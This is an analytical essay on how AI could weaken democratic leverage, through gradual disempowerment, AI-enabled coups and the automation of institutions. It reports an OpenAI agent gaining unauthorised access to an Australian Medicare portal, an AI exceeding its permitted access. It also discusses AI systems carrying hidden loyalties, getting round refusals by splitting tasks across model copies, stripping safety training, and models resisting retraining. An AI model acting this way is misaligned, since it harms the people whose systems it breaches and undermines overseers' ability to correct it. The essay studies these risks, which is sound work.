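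He also pointed out that states have existed for about five thousand years, while democracy has been common for only two hundred. Trends of that length often reverse, as democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe did. This is weaker evidence, because how often they reverse depends on which trends one counts. Christianity and Islam, for example, have lasted far longer than two centuries without reversing.

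His timeline is now outdated. He cited a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to match people at every task within about 150 years. In 2026, von Knebel called large-scale automation particularly likely within the next five to ten years. The shorter timeline makes premise 2 more plausible, since institutions would have less time to adapt, and they can be slow to change. Britain took 96 years to get from the Reform Act of 1832 to equal voting rights for men and women.

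Von Knebel adds that automation could weaken the advantages that have helped democracies survive. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2019 that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20 per cent. Democracies have also won most of their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully. And they have handled information better than the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process enough of it to run an economy from the centre. Von Knebel considers this last advantage the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government process enormous amounts of data. But Soviet planners also received false figures from managers who were afraid to report failure. AI would solve that problem only if the government could check the figures without relying on subordinates, for example with sensors and surveillance.

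### A slow loss of leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people could lose their influence without anyone planning to take it. According to the paper, people influence the economy, culture and the state both through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people to function. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

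If firms replace workers with AI, the income those workers earned goes to whoever owns the machines, and the economy shifts toward producing what the owners want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, since a company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that does not. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them easier to replace. In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

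The argument about culture bears on premise 3, because norms of legitimate power spread from person to person like other beliefs. Movements that ruined their followers have usually died out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that harmful ideas could last longer if AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read. Their early example is from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began calling itself Sydney and behaving erratically towards users. Conversations with it circulated widely online and ended up in the training data of later models, some of which now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but the process still depended on people, who spread the conversations because they found them interesting.

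Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could weaken citizens' influence over the state, even if elections continue. A government that taxes AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive. A government with automated police need not worry that officers will refuse an order or sympathise with a crowd. And if AI systems draft and interpret legislation, citizens may be unable to understand the rules that are supposed to protect them.

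The state might correct the economy, and public opinion might correct the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can also work against people. Companies enriched by AI can lobby governments and advertise to voters, as tobacco companies did for decades. This is possible, but they argue from incentives and do not show how strong each one will be. To make the theory easier to test, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make. If AI came to do a large part of all work while labour's share of income stayed near 60 per cent, the economic part of the theory would be hard to defend.

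Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI with oil. Rulers who depend on oil revenue have little reason to invest in their people, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that depend on AI revenue to behave the same way. The evidence that oil has this effect is disputed, but AI could reduce rulers' need for people more than oil does, because it could also do the work of the police officers and clerks whom even the richest oil state has to pay.

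The Gulf states suggest what a mild version might look like. Many of their citizens have secure government jobs and generous benefits, but little power to remove their rulers. Von Knebel thinks autocracies of this kind could prove the most stable, because they would be popular. The Gulf states are also a problem for the simplest form of the argument, because they show that being useful gives people leverage only if they are hard to replace and able to act together. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work but have far fewer rights than citizens. Employers can easily replace any one of them, and the government can deport those who organise.

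### Whether human work stays valuable

The stable labour share also supports the objection that automation won't end the need for human work. Machines have taken over weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people have always found other paid work. Automation can even make the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose that handling an insurance claim involves ten tasks of an hour each, and software takes over nine of them. A clerk who used to finish one claim in ten hours can now finish ten, so her employer may be willing to pay her more.

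But if the software later learns the tenth task, her employer will not pay her much more than it costs to run the software. Economists often point out, correctly, that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything, because it makes sense to use scarce machines where their advantage is greatest, but this does not guarantee a good wage. If an hour of computing costs a dollar and replaces an hour of office work, few employers will offer a person much more than a dollar for that hour. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. Rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that workers will keep their leverage.

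Some skills may stay scarce for a long time. Von Knebel notes that human talent is still a bottleneck in AI development, and that Chinese firms have recruited chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. These engineers have bargaining power, but they are few. A ruler who depends on ten thousand engineers can ignore nearly everyone else, much as Hume's sultan could ignore most of his subjects while he depended on his mamluks.

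The objection is strongest as a claim about timing. Police work, nursing, construction and repairs take place in unpredictable physical surroundings, and machines may take over these jobs much later than office work. If so, workers would not all lose their leverage at once, and electricians and nurses could still strike effectively after accountants no longer could. The most dramatic version of premise 4 requires different kinds of work to become replaceable at roughly the same time.

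### When revolt stops paying

Losing jobs and losing the ability to resist can happen at different times, and the order matters. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor gain from a revolt if θ > μ, where θ is the elite's share of income and μ is the share of income that the revolt would destroy. Automation could raise θ by moving income from wages to the owners of machines, and raise μ by giving the government better ways to fight back. Suppose θ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and μ from 0.3 to 0.8. The poor would gain from a revolt before these changes but not after both of them. If θ rises first, there is a period when they would gain more from a revolt than before, which gives them leverage to demand concessions. They would have no such period if μ rises first, because a revolt would already be too destructive by the time their share of income fell.

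| Situation | θ | μ | Income of the poor now | Income after a revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Workers lose income first | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Policing improves first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| After both changes | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |

After both changes, the poor have a smaller share of income than before and no longer gain from a revolt. But if workers lose income first, there is a dangerous period when they have more to gain from a revolt than ever. The elite would have to hand over 40% of all income to satisfy them, more than the 30% that taxes could raise in the earlier example. If policing improves first, people lose the ability to threaten a revolt while they still have their jobs, and they may not notice until they need it.

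If θ and μ rise steadily over the same period, they meet at about 0.63, two-thirds of the way through. The elite would stop needing to offer the vote before then. Halfway through, θ is 0.6 and μ is 0.55, so preventing a revolt costs only 0.05. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, occasional payments are then enough if the poor can threaten revolt in about 7 per cent of periods, compared with 63 per cent before automation.

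μ might not move in the direction these numbers assume. A revolt in an economy run by people stops production because workers flee or fight, but rebels who captured an automated factory intact might be able to keep it running. The model also measures shares of income, not amounts. If total income grew tenfold, the poor's 0.3 share would buy six times as much as their 0.5 share did before. They might be content with that, but they would have no way to defend it.

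### Shared ownership and early action by voters

A country could avoid the rise in θ by giving everyone a share in the machines. Alaska does something similar with oil. Its state investment fund has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend since 1982. A dividend from AI could give people a good income even if nobody wanted to hire them.

Kulveit and colleagues object that such schemes only move the problem. Citizens who once funded the government would now depend on it for income, which would give it leverage over them. Alaska's history partly supports this. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to $1,022 by vetoing part of its funding, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. But voters still had some influence, since the cut was unpopular and the next governor won office after promising larger payments.

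Shares that people own outright would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, because the government would have to seize them rather than just spend less. But owners would still depend on courts and officials to enforce their property rights, so wide ownership protects people only while political institutions work.

The objection I would expect most democrats to raise is that citizens still have the vote and can use it before their leverage disappears.

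Democracies could require human control of the police and army, tax AI profits, and write new rights into their constitutions. Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them, as voting rights outlasted conscription in Britain and the United States.

Weingast's model suggests why acting early is difficult. Citizens defend a limit together when they can all see someone cross it, but a ministry breaks no law when it replaces forty clerks with software. Each replacement may save money and improve the service, and governments fear falling behind rivals that automate faster. Waiting is also risky. Von Knebel cites research finding that only a fifth of democracies that begin sliding towards autocracy avoid a breakdown, and that economic development makes a slide less likely to start but does not help to stop one. Voters therefore have a real opportunity to act, but they would have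 to use it while most of the changes still looked harmless.

### A sudden seizure of power

Unlike a slow loss of leverage, which could take decades and leave every law in place, a coup takes days and needs people who are willing to break the law openly. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, legislators got past the troops and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick end of martial law partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

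People can also stop a coup after it has apparently succeeded. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to work for him and a general strike shut down the city. He could not govern without these workers, and he fled within five days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if machines did the work of such people. The paper describes three dangers. A head of state could openly order that military and government AI systems obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train systems to serve him, and they might pass every test and still serve him once the army used them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who tried to stop it. Davidson, a researcher at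 Forethought, discusses the paper in AXRP's episode *46* (2025).

Replacing officials with AI also removes the differences between them. In Granovetter's model, one official who refuses regardless of what her colleagues do can set off refusals among them. If each of ten officials independently has a one-in-five chance of being such a person, the chance that the office has at least one is about 89 per cent. If they are replaced by ten copies of an AI system that has the same one-in-five chance of refusing, and all the copies respond alike, the chance that any refuses is only one in five.

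There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is near. Generals are unlikely to hand their forces to a system they do not trust, and a partly automated army still contains people who can fight back. Those who take the threat more seriously reply that a plotter needs to control only enough of the army to defeat the rest before it organises. They add that military competition may push governments to automate before they can ensure that the systems are loyal. The second reply is more persuasive, because states facing strong rivals have often adopted weapons that threatened their own political order.

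Gradually replacing government staff with AI and using AI to stage a sudden coup are dangers that require different precautions. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems so that no small group controls them alone. These measures would not stop a government from lawfully replacing its staff with AI year after year. Such replacement could remove the clerks and soldiers who would have stopped a later coup, so a country could become vulnerable long before anyone attempted one.

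### Cheap AI in the hands of citizens

AI may also help those who resist. Citizens could use it to search government accounts for corruption, prepare lawsuits and organise protests. Von Knebel also cites a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside government within two decades. In the model of revolt, these changes would lower μ and give elites a reason to keep making concessions. Wider access to autonomous weapons would also arm criminals and terrorists.

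By Orwell's test, AI is both a tyrannical weapon and a democratic one. Only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable systems, but copying a finished one costs almost nothing, and anyone can download some of them. Who benefits depends on what the AI is used for. A single good system may be enough to find a false entry in a ministry's accounts. Watching every street in a country takes cameras, computing power and legal access to data, and governments have much more of these than citizens do. Cheap AI is therefore likely to help citizens more in exposing abuses than in defeating a government that no longer cares whether its abuses are exposed.

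### AI systems that refuse

If machines replace the officials who might refuse an unlawful order, developers could train the machines to refuse it too. Anthropic adopts this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The company observes that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed others to cooperate, and it wants Claude to regard itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, including assisting an attempt to gain illegitimate and extreme military, economic or social control. This absolute rule is for flagrant cases, and Claude is supposed to use judgement in the rest.

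Microsoft puts more weight on obedience in its draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes a strict chain of command in which models stay within the bounds that operators set and never expand their goals. They must not resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorised people, and any system they delegate work to must also accept shutdown. Users and operators cannot override the code's red lines, which include bans on helping with cyberattacks, mass harm and deception. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

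These red lines would hinder many coups, since plotters often need to deceive people or break into communications. But a president who ordered police to keep legislators out of parliament might not need to do either. Whether a model should help plan that operation would depend on how the final code defined mass harm and who counted as an authorised person.

A rule that models should refuse to help with a coup is also hard to enforce. A plotter can divide the coup into ordinary tasks, such as scheduling buses, checking passes and drafting an announcement, and give each to a separate copy of a model that has no information about the others. He can also repeat a request that has been refused. A soldier who has refused an order remembers it and may warn his friends, whereas a copy of a model can start each conversation with no record of the last. If a model refuses 99 times out of 100 and each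 attempt is independent, a plotter who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting it to comply at least once.

A more suspicious model would also refuse more harmless requests. Suppose one request in a million is part of a real seizure of power, and the model wrongly refuses one harmless request in a thousand. It would then refuse about a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Such mistakes are tolerable when someone wants help with an essay about coups, but not when an army is responding to an attack. This is a good reason to reserve absolute refusal for flagrant cases, even though careful plotters will try to make their requests look ordinary.

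### Who decides what is legitimate

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break the law, particularly when they work for the government. This standard is relatively clear. Legislatures and courts would decide what the systems may do, and companies would have less room to impose their own politics.

Rulers can also seize power through the law, however. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. Police had already arrested many Communist deputies, and stormtroopers intimidated the deputies who came to vote. An AI system that checked only whether parliament had passed the act might have helped to enforce it. A system that checks only whether an act is legal could also wrongly refuse to help with an illegal one. Nepal's president broke the constitution when he appointed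 Sushila Karki interim prime minister in 2025, but the appointment led towards an election and many of the protesters supported it.

Under the broader tests in Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud, coercion and evasion of legal limits, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or secret. The Enabling Act fails on process and accountability. Karki's appointment does well on openness and accountability but less well on process. These answers seem right, but they require judgement, and people with different politics will often disagree about them.

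The dispute over the 60-day limit on American military operations would be harder still. Suppose an officer had asked an AI system to plan another boat strike after the deadline in November 2025, when no court had settled whether the limit applied to the strikes. The system would have had to either refuse, overruling the executive on a disputed point of law, or comply, accepting the executive's view of its own powers. A human officer faces the same choice but decides only for herself, while a company that trains a model decides for every copy of it.

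A company that decides which government orders its models will carry out becomes a gatekeeper that voters cannot remove, a kind of power Lazar criticised in the case of contact-tracing apps. If governments write the rules instead, the people the rules are meant to restrain will have a say in them. Using models from several companies with different rules would at least keep one set of rules from applying everywhere, and it would restore some of the variety of a human workforce.

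### Whether obedience and refusal conflict

A model can refuse to help with a coup and still let people switch it off, much as a conscientious objector refuses to fight but does not resist arrest. Anthropic relies on this distinction in its constitution for Claude, which gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight because current models may have flawed values that they fail to detect. The constitution says that if Anthropic itself engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining.

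The conflict arises when the authorised people are the ones seizing power. If a model must accept modification, they can retrain it until it no longer refuses. This may not be difficult. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. They had the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The leaders of an AI company would also have its models' weights, as would a government that took the company over.

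A model that resisted retraining would close this gap but create a worse one. If it wrongly concluded that its developers were plotting a coup, or if its own values were bad, nobody could correct it. A model able to defy a dictator could also defy an elected government. Anthropic and Microsoft have good reason to insist on human control, because people can verify so little about a model's values yet.

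An AI's refusal to help can delay a seizure of power but cannot prevent one by itself, because people can change the model. How much protection the refusal gives depends on how many people must agree to the change. If one executive can order it in secret, the refusal adds little. If the change requires approval from several independent bodies and leaves a record that outsiders can inspect, plotters again need the cooperation of people who might say no. These people would be engineers, auditors and officials whom most citizens have never heard of, and there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers and clerks.

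This protection also depends on whether the AI systems used in a coup are trained to refuse. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company says it does not fully fit some models built for specialised uses. Microsoft's code covers only its own models. A coup would depend most on the system a government trains for its army, and the government can leave such refusals out of that system unless a law requires them.

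## What AI is doing to institutions now

Benefit offices, police forces, newspapers and universities already use AI, though no government has yet replaced its army or civil service with it. Their experience is some of the best evidence on premise 4, although much of it involves systems far weaker than those of late 2026.

### The claim that AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue that AI will wear down courts, universities, the press and democracy even if nobody intends it to. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or law. Hospitals and courts are organisations that put those norms into practice, so a court could keep its building, judges and legal powers after the institution behind it had withered. They blame the design of AI systems, which tempts people to hand over to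 AI the work that sustains institutions. They think this erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another.

Institutions keep their expertise partly because new staff learn from experienced colleagues. Hartzog and Silbey think AI disrupts this even when its answers are correct, because people then practise less and employers value them less. When its answers are wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistakes.

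Some evidence supports them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, not randomly chosen groups, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

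Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) found nearly the opposite in customer support, where they followed 5,172 agents as their company introduced software that suggested replies. On average, agents with the software resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and novices gained the most. During outages, agents who had used the software still worked faster than they had before they got it. Its suggestions drew on the best agents' habits, as recorded in old conversations, so newcomers got know-how they would otherwise have learned slowly from colleagues. The software also made the company less dependent on its best agents, who gained little from it.

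Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI can only recombine what it has learned and rarely produces an original idea. This claim is out of date, because by late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

The evidence on isolation is mixed. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, which gives a company a reason to stop pairing people up. But AI also helped technical and commercial staff propose ideas outside their own specialities, which normally requires departments to talk to each other. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received it, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative and 42 per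 cent less trustworthy. AI could plausibly damage trust at work in this way, though people also lose respect for colleagues who send them bad work made without AI.

The argument about decisions is the most relevant to power. When an insurer's software rejects a claim, the patient may never learn which rule it applied or whether there was a good reason for it. Hartzog and Silbey think an institution corrects its rules because the people who apply them can notice a bad result, object and sometimes refuse. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 did not pass on a computer's false warning of an American missile attack.

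### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In a footnote, Hartzog and Silbey cite a Dutch scandal in which they say AI falsely accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without seeing why they had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so foreigners were more likely to come under suspicion. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs often had to repay the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

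The model influenced whom officials checked, but the officials themselves accused these parents. They demanded full repayment because they read the law strictly, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Many families came under suspicion without the model, because investigators treated everyone who used a particular childcare agency as a suspect. The case supports Hartzog and Silbey's point about hidden reasons, but judges who published their reasons also failed these parents for years.

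The model moved power from parents to the tax authority and, within it, from the officials who handled cases to the people who chose the model's risk factors. The norm that the state must give reasons and treat people equally lost its force for these families, but later recovered. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority, and in December 2022 the government opened a public register of its algorithms. The prime minister's party still came first in the March 2021 election, and he stayed in office.

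Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, when many people deal with institutions that work badly. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Paul Horwitz, who discusses both papers in a review for Jotwell, says that Perlman is weighing harms against benefits in the ordinary way, while Hartzog and Silbey want precautions against a possibly irreversible loss.

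Horwitz also doubts that AI started the decline. He points to a revolt at the New York Times in 2020, when reporters demanded a say over the separate opinion section and its editor lost his job. Horwitz thinks this showed that many staff no longer accepted the paper's divisions and hierarchy. He compares AI to "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". If he is right, it will be hard to tell how much of any later damage comes from AI, just as Sharp could not separate the effect of steel axes from the effects of everything else that reached the Yir Yoront with them.

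### AI alongside markets and bureaucracies

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that AI is not a unique threat to institutions. They call large language models a "social technology", a way of organising relations between people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these work by simplifying. A price or a census category leaves out most of what is true about a product or a person so that millions of strangers can deal with one another.

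The details that a simplification leaves out can affect who gains from it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't need to inspect each load. The owners of grain elevators, the large storehouses where farmers sold their crops, learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar conflicts, in which people may know that a system is hurting them but be unable to say what it leaves out.

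They think AI could help a bureaucracy with some tasks, such as translating between the jargons of the US armed services, or combining paper files in Nebraska with statistics from Florida that nobody had thought to put together. But they see two limits on replacing officials. First, public bodies have conflicting goals. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and stimulating the economy, and no formula can settle how to trade one off against the other. Second, statistical models do best on common cases. A human official who meets a strange case may rethink what the policy is for, while software applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence.

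The point about conflicting goals is the stronger of the two, because it would hold however capable AI became. A very capable system might propose a good compromise, but somebody would still have to decide whose interests came first. The point about unusual cases depends on how well AI handles them, which could change with better systems.

Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will give rulers perfect control of their officials. China's leaders have long judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and officials have manipulated them in response. If leaders rely on AI-written reports instead, officials can manipulate the documents that the AI reads. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear. That would make an AI-enabled coup harder, but it would not restore ordinary people's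 leverage.

Beliefs about what AI will soon do can shift power even before the technology exists. After the 2024 US election, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to the Department of Government Efficiency, which was planning deep cuts to the federal workforce, whether losing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and make most of those jobs unnecessary. The cuts had many causes, but to the extent that this belief contributed, it helped move power from career officials to the White House.

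*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and companies. Its reason is that these systems already decide who gets a loan or an interview, often with little human involvement. It does not claim that they are conscious. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a mistake to treat language models as agents with motives of their own. The Dutch scandal fits their view better, since the tax authority gained the power, not the model. But it is harder to describe an AI agent as a tool when it acts in ways nobody asked for.

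### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is the best-known case against expecting sudden upheaval from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species that might soon become superintelligent. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that AI is unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025), from that September, stresses that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

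They have kept their main claim through the AI progress of 2026 but now state more clearly when it would fail. In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example if AI begins to improve itself. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study such self-improvement and the obstacles that slow AI's effects. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though one that needs "serious reforms".

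This position is compatible with much of premises 1 and 2, because if institutions need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose, technology can undermine them. The dispute is mostly about whether there will be time for those reforms. Kapoor and colleagues think AI has improved much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Much of the work of government is open-ended, so this is a good reason to expect government to change slowly. But an authority can gain a great deal of power from a narrow task that AI does well, such as recognising faces.

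### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the months after unrest in their area.

Beraja and his co-authors used variation in the weather to test whether facial recognition technology reduced unrest. Simply comparing places that had bought the technology with places that had not could mislead, because officials who expect trouble buy more of it. Weather affects how much people protest, but nobody can choose it. In areas that had already bought a lot of the technology, weather that normally favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The same areas may also have hired more police or bought other equipment, so the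 estimated effect of AI could include some of the effect of those measures.

The companies also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a police contract, some of them for ordinary customers. In later work on exports, the same researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, particularly when they faced unrest. They found no such pattern in AI exports from the United States.

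The clearest evidence so far that AI can weaken people's ability to resist a government comes from China, but the effect has limits. In November 2022 crowds in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite surveillance cameras, and the government soon lifted most of the restrictions. Police then used phone data and other surveillance to trace protesters. Yang (2026), cited by Farrell and Shalizi, adds that repression makes people hide what they think, which deprives a government of the data it needs to predict dissent.

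In China, power moved from potential protesters to local governments and, to a lesser extent, to the companies that supply them. No norm of legitimate power clearly changed. The Chinese constitution already guaranteed freedom of assembly and demonstration, and officials ignored this when it suited them. AI made that existing practice easier. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, it lowered the cost of repression, though police officers still had to make the arrests.

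### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies. Anthropic did not allow the department to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might help an adversary sabotage US systems. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that night.

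Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the president's order and the designation while the case continued, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The California ruling protected Anthropic from retaliation but did not require the department to buy from a company whose terms it disliked.

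Each side could appeal to an accepted norm. The department could say that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how a country defends itself, while Anthropic could say that any seller may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. Anthropic also argued that the law had not kept up with AI. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI makes it practical to combine them into a profile of almost anyone. As with wiretaps in the 1920s, limiting a technology to "lawful use" does little if the law was written before the technology existed.

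For a few months, Anthropic could veto some military uses of its models. The department took that power back by turning to other suppliers, although OpenAI said that its own agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A refusal restrains a government only if the government can't easily replace whoever refuses. The dispute did not establish a norm about who should set such limits, but it made the question public, which doesn't happen when a ministry quietly replaces its clerks.

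*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who has worked on oversight at Meta, gives another reason not to rely on a company's veto. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces its own constitution for Claude and can rewrite it at any time. The essay compares the company with Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerance did not bind his successors. It proposes an outside board of five to seven members that could delay a model's release by 90 days. Such a board would make the company's limits more likely to survive a change of leadership, but it could not stop the government from buying from another company.

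### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

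The agent briefly gained access that Australian law reserves for authorised people. The shift in power over information lasted longer. For about three months the government did not know about the breach, so it could not investigate, warn anyone or change its rules. It depended on a foreign company to learn that its own system had been breached. Australia has required organisations to report serious data breaches since 2018, but the duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report a breach it hasn't noticed.

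The prime minister's reaction to the incident suggests that Australians still firmly hold the norm against unauthorised access. There is no agreed rule, however, about how quickly the owner of an AI agent must tell the victim. This gap fits the modest version of premise 3, in which existing norms do not yet cover a new kind of actor. *The Digital Gorilla* is more persuasive here than in the Dutch case, because the agent crossed a boundary that its owner had no authority to cross. But the agent gained no lasting power, and OpenAI remains the obvious party to hold responsible.

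### Whether laws can keep up

In all these cases, people eventually noticed a problem and began to respond. The argument from speed is that they will have less and less time to do so. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how many hours it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

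If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. The table shows this growth over the time that each of four recent laws took from formal proposal to signature or final approval.

| Law | Time to pass | Growth in time horizon over that time, at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | 5 weeks | 1.3 times |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 9 months | 6 times |
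| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 9 months | 6 times |
| European Union's AI Act, 2021 to 2024 | 37 months | 1,200 times |

The last figure is hypothetical, since AI was improving more slowly when the EU was writing its law. Even so, lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A law that passes quickly may still take effect slowly. Colorado passed its law in only five weeks, but in 2025 it postponed the start date from February to June 2026.

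The comparison exaggerates the problem in one way. A time horizon measures what a model can do in tests, and doubling it does not make a police force that uses the model twice as powerful. Kapoor and colleagues would add that METR's figure mostly reflects tasks with checkable answers, though METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Lawmakers also depend on AI companies for evidence about how fast AI is changing. In another report that month, which Anthropic had commissioned, METR estimated that the company's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, supposedly because it might help competitors.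 The company may have a good reason, but a legislature could not check the estimate from the published report.

### A constitutional moment

The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2025 that AI creates a "constitutional moment", a time when a society has to renegotiate its most basic norms and institutions. He asks us to imagine that ten million alien refugees crash on Earth and cannot leave. Their needs, values and abilities differ from ours, so people could not simply apply the old rules and would have to work out with the aliens how to live together. Bales thinks AI calls for a similar renegotiation because its effects will be broad and may be rapid, and because it could reduce the need for the many people who now help carry out decisions.

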